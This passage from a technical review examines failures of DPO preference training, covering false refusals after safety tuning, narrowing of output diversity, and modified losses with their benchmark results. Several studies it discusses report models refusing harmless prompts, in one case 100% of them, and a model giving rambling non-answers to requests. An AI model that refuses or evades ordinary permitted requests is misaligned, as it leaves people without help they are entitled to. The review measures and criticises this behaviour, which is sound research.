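In a Hausa study, by contrast, DPO appears to have nearly eliminated the false refusals that SFT added. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety examples translated from English. One version used 3,000 examples that people had corrected, and the other added 7,000 uncorrected ones. Google's Gemini judged the responses to 200 benign and 500 harmful prompts. The helpfulness and quality scores run from 0 to 1.

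| Version | Benign prompts refused | Helpfulness on benign prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse, but their other results suggest that it mostly undid the SFT. After DPO, the model scored close to the original model on all three measures, and the original wrote poor Hausa. In the published examples, the original model and both DPO models answer one question in Chinese, and one DPO response is almost identical to the original model's. A fault in the test, such as leaving out the parameters added during SFT, could produce the same pattern.

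The paper also reports that every version refused 100% of harmful prompts, but the judge's instructions count a response as safe if it either refuses or gives harmless information. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, one DPO model rambles about the shop's history, and the paper notes "no refusal" for that response. The 100% figure therefore shows only that the judge found no harmful answers. The judge rated 94–95% of the DPO models' responses to harmful prompts as low quality.

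The false refusal rate has a similar problem, because the judge's "refused" category includes unhelpful non-answers. Since helpfulness also changed little or fell, the drop from 40.5% to 11.0% is weak evidence that DPO improved the model's judgment. The earlier rise from 9.6% to 40.5% happened during SFT, so DPO did not cause it.

### When the training data reward refusing

Safety data can make a model refuse almost everything even without DPO. When Zbib and colleagues ran SFT on refusals alone, Llama's false refusal rate rose from 10.4% to 100% within ten training steps. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training raised the refusal rate to more than 20% on harmless prompts that look toxic. Its explanation, which doesn't depend on the DPO loss, is that these prompts and harmful ones have similar gradients. If two prompts affect the model's parameters in similar ways,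 learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other.

The wording of safety examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety training on explicit refusals with training on explanations of why a request is a problem. Explanations alone led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. A model trained on both had more false refusals than one trained on explanations alone, so the refusal statements seem to cause some of the false refusals.

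*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes a similar effect within DPO. The team tried two ways of building safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. In both, the rejected response came from the SFT model. The preferred response was either a refusal written by a person or one that the SFT model wrote under a system prompt instructing it to refuse. Training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The SFT model's own refusals caused neither problem, so the team used those.

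Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, because the SFT model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals. The difference could also arise because pairs with a human-written refusal differ in style as well as content, so training on them changes more than the decision to refuse. The report gives no refusal rates for the two schemes, so the size of the effect can't be judged. Using a model's own refusals doesn't guarantee that it will refuse more. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, most pairs contained two such refusals, and training on them made the models refuse less.

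The clearest improvement comes from pairs that reward both answering and declining. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on legal questions, each with a passage of text. If the passage did not contain the answer, the model had to reply "Given context is not sufficient to answer." Each of the 1,918 training questions produced two pairs. One used the right passage, with the answer as the preferred response and the fixed sentence as the rejected one. The other used a passage from an unrelated document, with the preference reversed.

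| Passage supplied | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong passage | 87.3% | 99.3% |

In Maniyar and colleagues' experiments, DPO made the model less cautious when the passage contained the information it needed and more cautious when it didn't. The "risk-averse behavior" they describe occurred before DPO training, and they traced it to the prompt. Once they removed the instruction to decline when the passage was insufficient, the model almost always answered when given the right passage. When given the wrong passage, it often said in its own words that the information was missing, but in other cases it invented an answer.

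The test used 150 questions, but neither right-passage figure works out to a whole number out of 150, so some responses must be missing from that row. The change is too large for this to matter much. The lack of an SFT comparison is a larger limitation. SFT on the preferred responses might have taught the same distinction, in which case the change would be due more to the balanced data than to DPO. The starting model had probably already been through DPO at Meta, so "before DPO" here means before this additional round.

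The effect of the DPO loss itself on false refusals is still unmeasured, because none of these studies compares false refusals after training the same model on the same pairs with DPO and with another loss. With the loss fixed, Zbib and colleagues changed only the model, and Li and colleagues changed only the pairs. Both changes affected refusals. There is even less evidence on hedging, since none of the studies counts correct answers that contain unnecessary qualifications.

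### Whether DPO narrows the range of outputs

The evidence that DPO makes models stick to familiar outputs is stronger. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined saved versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained a Think line, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct line, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

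The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning, leaving out the written reasoning. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In both lines, SFT removed more diversity than DPO did. DPO removed so little diversity in the Think line partly because SFT had already removed most of it. But DPO also removed a much smaller share of the remaining diversity in the Think line (about a tenth) than in the Instruct line (over a third).

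Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the composition of the training data. The two lines' data did differ at the DPO stage, where the Instruct line's preference data included extra pairs from multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. But the two lines also entered DPO with different weights, and the study can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. DPO also doesn't narrow outputs on every task. It slightly increased diversity on GSM8K in the Instruct line and on three mathematics and coding tasks in the Think line.

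SFT doesn't always narrow them either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be too varied as well as too uniform, and that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target in both cases.

Other evidence suggests that the loss contributes. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a DPO-trained model used only 31 different words in a word-generation test, some far more often than others. The paper also cites experiments that replaced the KL penalty behind DPO with other measures of distance between the trained and reference models. The standard penalty, reverse KL, gave the best accuracy and the least diversity. Forward KL, which swaps the roles of the two models, gave the most diversity but lower accuracy. The paper's remedy keeps the preference loss and changes which responses go into the pairs, so the data matter too.

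Developers often want narrower output on near-deterministic tasks. If a base model gives six different answers to an arithmetic problem and the trained model gives only the right one, diversity has fallen because the errors are gone. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the diversity lost across all of post-training came from removing errors. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when they compared correct programs alone, so most of it came from removing wrong ones. On IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy the same instruction, 83% of the loss remained among correct responses.

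## What happens when the loss or the preference pairs are changed

Researchers have proposed many repairs for DPO, and each can also help test what causes a failure. If changing one component while keeping everything else fixed removes the failure, then the failure depended on that component. It may have depended on others too, in which case changing any one of them is enough to remove it. A repair that adds a term to the loss gives weaker evidence than one that removes something, because the new term may offset a fault without changing its cause.

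### One pair under five losses

In the earlier example about counting customers, two outcomes had the same DPO loss even though the probability of the right query rose from 1.8% to 5.0% in one and fell to 0.25% in the other. Four modified losses give these outcomes different values. In the formulas below, r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

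loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l − λ max(0, −r_w) )

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add an NLL term and divide it by the length of the response:

loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l ) − α log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f, usually just below 1:

loss = −log σ( r_w − f r_l )

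Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

loss = −log σ( r_w − β log( π_mix(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ), where π_mix = λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref

The table applies each loss to the example, with β at 0.1 and a preferred query of ten tokens.

| Loss | At the start | Right query rises to 5.0% | Right query falls to 0.25% |
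|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.913 |
| DPO with NLL term, α = 1 | 1.093 | 0.737 | 1.037 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.452 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.612 | 0.761 |

All four modified losses are lower for the first outcome than for the second, but only DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO give the second a higher loss than no training. With DPO-Shift, the difference in loss between the two outcomes is tiny.

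Bounded DPO also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability of the rejected response, however unlikely that response becomes under the trained model. The loss can therefore stay below its starting value only if the preferred response keeps at least (1 − λ) of its reference probability. With λ at 0.5, the right query can't drop below 0.9%. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair and a loss that falls at every step. They also prove that the best solution gives the preferred response a probability of 1, which is ideal when only one output is right.

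### Pairs that differ by a few characters

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* that preference data for mathematics contain many near-identical pairs, some only one token apart. In their example, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference model had given the two equal probabilities, the log-ratio gap would be ln 16, or 2.8, and the margin only 0.28 at a β of 0.1. The gradient's weighting factor would then be 0.43, not much below its starting value of 0.5. DPO therefore keeps making strong updates on a pair that the model already gets right, and these updates fall entirely on very few tokens.

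A higher β would make the push fade sooner, but Mao and colleagues point out that it could leave the model undertrained on pairs that overlap less. DPO-Positive instead addresses the fall in the preferred response's probability. Once that probability is back at its reference value, its penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. In a toy test by Cho and colleagues, with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive kept the preferred response's probability from falling but hardly raised it on one prompt. Some responses outside the training pairs still gained probability.

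The results on real models are mixed. In the mathematics tests by Oh and colleagues, where DPO-Positive appears as DPOP, it did better than DPO on one model and worse on the other two. Those tests didn't separate near-identical pairs from the rest, so they don't isolate the case where the penalty should matter most. (A newer method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) is also abbreviated DPOP, but it penalises the reference model's own most likely response. On an exact task, that response may be the right answer.)

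### Adding an NLL term

Pang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that changing the loss can remove a failure. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat, graded them by their final answers and made ten preference pairs per problem. They used a similar procedure for MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent after one round of training.

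| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On MATH, DPO after SFT lost 6.3 points of accuracy, and adding the NLL term to DPO avoided this drop. SFT on the preferred solutions doesn't explain the whole benefit, since DPO with the NLL term beat it by 7.9 points on GSM8K. SFT raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones, while DPO with the NLL term raised the probability of right solutions and lowered that of wrong ones.

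Likelihood displacement explains only part of this. On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the NLL term. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, they became slightly more likely even under plain DPO. Plain DPO still did much worse than the combined loss on MATH, even though the preferred solutions did not become less likely on average.

The comparison is limited because Pang and colleagues describe tuning α and β but not a separate hyperparameter search for plain DPO, and a poor learning rate alone can turn a gain from DPO into a loss. Their prompt also required a set phrase before the final answer, so the term may have improved the format, the reasoning or both.

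Adding an NLL term doesn't always help. It made DPO worse on one of the models that Oh and colleagues tested, and its effect was within the noise in the query-only SQL experiment. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the solutions come from other models.

The NLL weight α is also easy to misread, because two developers who both report an α of 1 could be using very different losses. Cho and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.1 and α at 1, the NLL term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, but that assumes the term isn't divided by length. Pang and colleagues do divide it, so for a 200-token solution its strength is 1/200, or 0.005, while DPO's starts at 0.05. The NLL term becomes the stronger of the two only after the margin passes about 2.9.

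An SFT term meant to retain existing skills can fail badly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined such a term with length-normalised DPO and measured accuracy on three exact tasks. Over six random seeds, accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points on information extraction, 3.3 points on JSON and 32.5 points on routing. The loss function was the same for all three tasks, so the difference must come from the tasks and their data, or from what the starting model had learned about each.

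### Weakening the push against rejected responses

DPO-Shift tests whether the push against rejected responses is too strong by multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor f. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, the loss doesn't change under standard DPO, where f is 1. It increases when f is 0.95, which discourages the shared fall, and decreases when f is 1.05, which rewards it.

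When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with f at 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. With f at 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, so those responses were much more likely. However, lowering f also shrinks the preference gap, and the model ranks fewer test pairs correctly.

Perplexity improved greatly, but chat quality didn't improve with it. On MT-Bench, where another model scores replies out of ten, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with f at 0.95 and 6.51 with plain DPO. Qwen2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Across 16 settings of f, including some that changed during training, DPO-Shift beat DPO in seven with Llama and three with Qwen. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so small differences mean little. DPO-Shift did better in head-to-head comparisons when f was close to 1, but the judge saw a reference answer and considered how close each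 reply was to it, which favours a method designed to make the preferred responses more likely.

Yang and colleagues didn't test exact formats, but *3D-Properties* provides some evidence. Its remedy, Flex-DPO, is the same loss under another name, and its best setting corresponds to an f of 0.8. Flex-DPO helped with the form of Chinese poems but made almost no difference on MATH.

Cho and colleagues tested Bounded DPO directly against the other repairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback for evaluation on IFEval, and on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, for evaluation on GSM8K. The IFEval score is the average of the strict and lenient scores.

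| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first each time, but by small amounts. On the strictest measure, the 7B model trained with Bounded DPO followed every instruction in 14 more of the 541 prompts than the one trained with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so a different random seed might change the order. DPO also beat SFT on IFEval with the 0.5B model, so these results don't show Bounded DPO repairing a format that DPO had broken.

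### Controlling outputs that nobody labelled

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, look for the fault in how developers apply the DPO loss to a finite dataset. They rewrite the loss as two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often that response is preferred. The second is a regulariser that pulls all implicit rewards towards the same value, which keeps the model close to its reference.

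The regulariser doesn't use the labels, so in principle it could cover every possible output, but standard DPO calculates it only for the responses in the pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that calculating it over all outputs removes the ambiguity. If a best solution exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled outputs change by the same factor, those of preferred responses by a larger factor, and those of rejected responses by a smaller one.

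Listing every output is impossible, so PRO groups all unlabelled outputs into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. The version for preference pairs, PRO-P, is equivalent to DPO with extra pairs in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response.

Models A and B from the earlier example show the effect. At a β of 0.1, the implicit rewards of the right answer and the other outputs differ by 0.12 in Model A and by 0.33 in Model B, which gives most of its probability to those other outputs. A tie between the right answer and the other outputs therefore penalizes Model B more than Model A, even though DPO can't distinguish the two.

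The method is less precise for long outputs. Any single long response has a negligible probability, so the group has nearly 100% of the probability before and after training, and its implicit reward stays close to zero. The extra ties then mainly stop the labelled responses from moving too far. They can't detect format drift, which would be a shift from well-formed to malformed outputs within the group.

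Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over several values of β. The IFEval score was 2.4 after SFT, 19.2 after DPO and 29.0 after PRO-P. DPO therefore improved a weak starting model, but PRO-P improved it more, and its gain over DPO on checkable instructions is the largest among these modified losses. PRO-P also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench (6.06 against 5.52) and about the same on the ARC science questions (61.3 against 61.8).

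In another experiment, Pythia-6.9B was trained on a dialogue dataset with DPO and with PRO-P. With DPO, responses became much longer during training and won fewer comparisons, while with PRO-P, length and win rate stayed steady. The data and starting model were the same, so this length growth depended on the loss, although biased pairs can also cause it.

### What the repairs cost in chat

Mao and colleagues argue that adding an SFT-style term prevents collapse on mathematics but weakens chat performance. They compared models trained with different losses on the same chat pairs. Of these losses, SLiC-HF and ORPO include an SFT term. BNF, the loss they propose, pushes less hard on a rejected token as that token becomes less likely. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and length-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, both in per cent.

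| Loss | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 | 19.2 | 42.7 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 29.8 | 42.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 49.1 | 66.6 | 28.9 | 43.6 |
| ORPO | 49.6 | 74.8 | 33.4 | 36.9 |
| IPO | 50.1 | 79.9 | 25.4 | 35.8 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 35.2 | 39.7 |

The Llama results support the argument about chat, since both losses with an SFT term score about 11 points below DPO on Arena-Hard, but ORPO beats DPO in the Mistral results. Neither loss is DPO with an NLL term, so how much adding one to DPO would hurt chat performance remains uncertain.

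Which loss lowered GSM8K scores more depended on the starting model and its preference pairs. On Llama, DPO lowered the score by eight points, while IPO did not lower it. On Mistral, DPO lowered it by half a point and IPO by nearly seven. The drop on Llama therefore doesn't seem to be due to the DPO loss alone.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found little difference between loss functions in a larger test. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 DPO variants, using five seeds for each, and none was significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K. Because it corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, the test could have missed gains of about a point. It would have detected an effect as large as the 11 points that Pang and colleagues found, unless results varied widely between seeds. Either the NLL term helps only in some settings, or plain DPO was poorly tuned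 in the earlier experiment.

### Changing the pairs and keeping the loss

Several earlier results show that changing the preference pairs can change the outcome even when the loss stays the same. Filtering out pairs with similar responses reversed a fall in refusals, and including written reasoning in SQL training turned mixed results into consistent gains. The effect of who wrote the responses still has to be separated from the effects of their quality and similarity.

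In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as judged by a reward model. DPO on the new pairs beat DPO on the original ones in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with preferred responses from the improved model, won 52.1% of comparisons against the first round and 58.6% against the original.

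These gains in chat are modest, and the experiment changed both the source and the quality of the preferred responses. The final model also had an extra round of training. So the results support using better preferred responses but don't establish that on-policy responses are better than equally good borrowed ones. The Baichuan2 experiment on MATH has a similar problem, because its borrowed rejected responses came from a weaker model.

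Kim and colleagues also tested single gradient steps and found that the effect on a preferred response depended on the rest of the dataset. A step on one pair made the preferred response more likely, but a step on the whole batch made many preferred responses less likely. They attribute this to responses with related meanings affecting one another.

New pairs generated by the trained model seem to help more than extra pairs from the original model. Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs from the original model and reached 74.8% on GSM8K, up from 73.1%. When they instead used the trained model to generate a second set, they reached 78.0%, and two more rounds raised this to 81.6%. Each round also updated the reference model, so the new pairs may not account for all of the gain.

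Resampling the rejected responses doesn't always help. *Conditional information Retrieval for Longitudinal Survey Harmonisation* (2026) trained models to name the concepts behind survey questions. Choosing new rejected responses during training, instead of only once at the start, improved DPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but made it worse for another model. Overall, DPO with resampling didn't beat SFT.

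### What repeated training on a model's own outputs can do

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when a model keeps generating its own training data. They work mainly with IPO, extend the analysis to DPO, and simulate both on sets of four responses without training a language model.

When the preferences form a certain kind of consistent ranking and each round uses the latest model as its reference, the model eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked response. Keeping part of a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come very close. This reduces variety in chat, but on an exact task with a reliable checker it makes the model always give the right answer. If the checker wrongly accepts a malformed output, repeated training could make that fault permanent.

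The results of Pang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. On ARC-Challenge, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 over three rounds because the model gave too few wrong answers.

Preferences can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The model may then oscillate and never settle. For three such responses, let each win with probability 0.5 + a, let k be the share of the latest model in the reference, s the share of on-policy samples, and b the strength of the update (the inverse of IPO's τ). Chen and colleagues prove that oscillation occurs when

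k² + (a × b × s)²/3 > 1

With a fixed reference (k = 0), 90% win rates and τ = 0.1, this happens when more than 43% of the samples are on-policy. A judge that compares outputs two at a time can create such a circle, but a checker that scores each output separately can't, because scores always produce a ranking.

### Matching length and style

When the two responses in a preference pair differ only in the fault, the model can learn little else from them. The pairs used to train the byte-level model and Ling were built on this principle.

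However, matching makes the two responses more alike, and similar responses are most at risk of likelihood displacement. In ExCoT, training on the most similar pairs gave the worst results when GPT-4o had written the solutions, but not when the model being trained had written them. This suggests that matched pairs are safer when they are also on-policy, although the two rounds of ExCoT differed in other ways.

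None of these studies directly compared a model trained on matched pairs with one trained on unmatched pairs while keeping the number of examples, the faults and the loss the same. Mao and colleagues did remove one response from every pair, using BNF, which doesn't need pairs. GSM8K accuracy rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 54.8% to 49.3%. Removing responses also halved the data, so less training could explain both changes.

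### Changing both on the same task

Researchers would have to test all four combinations of old and new losses and pairs to find out whether a failure needs a particular loss and particular pairs together. *P²-DPO* (2026) comes close, as it changes both in one set of experiments on models that take images and text. One of its accuracy tests was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains. The full method had an F1 score (which balances missed objects against invented ones) of 87.4. Removing either of its two kinds of preference pair lowered this to 85.8 or 85.3, while removing either of its two changes to the loss lowered it to 86.2 or 86.7. The pairs mattered slightly more, but each test removed only one component, so the results don't show how the components interact.

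Guo and colleagues give a clearer example of an interaction, though their responses were labelled individually as good or bad. They discarded 99% of the good responses and trained with the β that had worked best on the full dataset. The model produced repeated and meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix this, but strengthening the regulariser sevenfold raised the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% for the full dataset. Either better-balanced data or a stronger regulariser was enough to prevent the failure, so it depended on both the data and the regulariser.

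### Which repairs have been tested on format

| Change | Tests of format or checkable instructions | Tests of exact answers | Chat tests | Keeps the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | IFEval | GSM8K, MATH | None reported here | No |
| NLL term | IFEval | GSM8K, MATH, ARC, SQL | Related losses only | No |
| DPO-Shift | Poems and slogans, as Flex-DPO | MATH, as Flex-DPO | MT-Bench, win rates | No |
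| Bounded DPO | IFEval | GSM8K | None reported here | No |
| PRO-P | IFEval | ARC and other question sets | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | No |
| New pairs from the model itself | Share of SQL queries that run | SQL, MATH | Win rates | Yes |

IFEval is only a partial test of format, because not all its instructions concern structure and the models in these experiments were trained on general chat pairs. An accuracy score can hide format failures entirely. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports one score of 62.9% when the scoring software searched the text for an answer, but only 10.7% when it required the specified format.

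Whether a repaired method still counts as DPO depends partly on convention. Four of the modified losses become ordinary DPO at one setting: DPO with an NLL term at α = 0, DPO-Positive at λ = 0, DPO-Shift at f = 1, and Bounded DPO at λ = 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the NLL term is a standard option in TRL, a widely used training library. Meta described its training of Llama 3 as DPO although it used both that term and token masking. A report that "DPO" preserved a format may therefore be about a different loss from the one that failed elsewhere.
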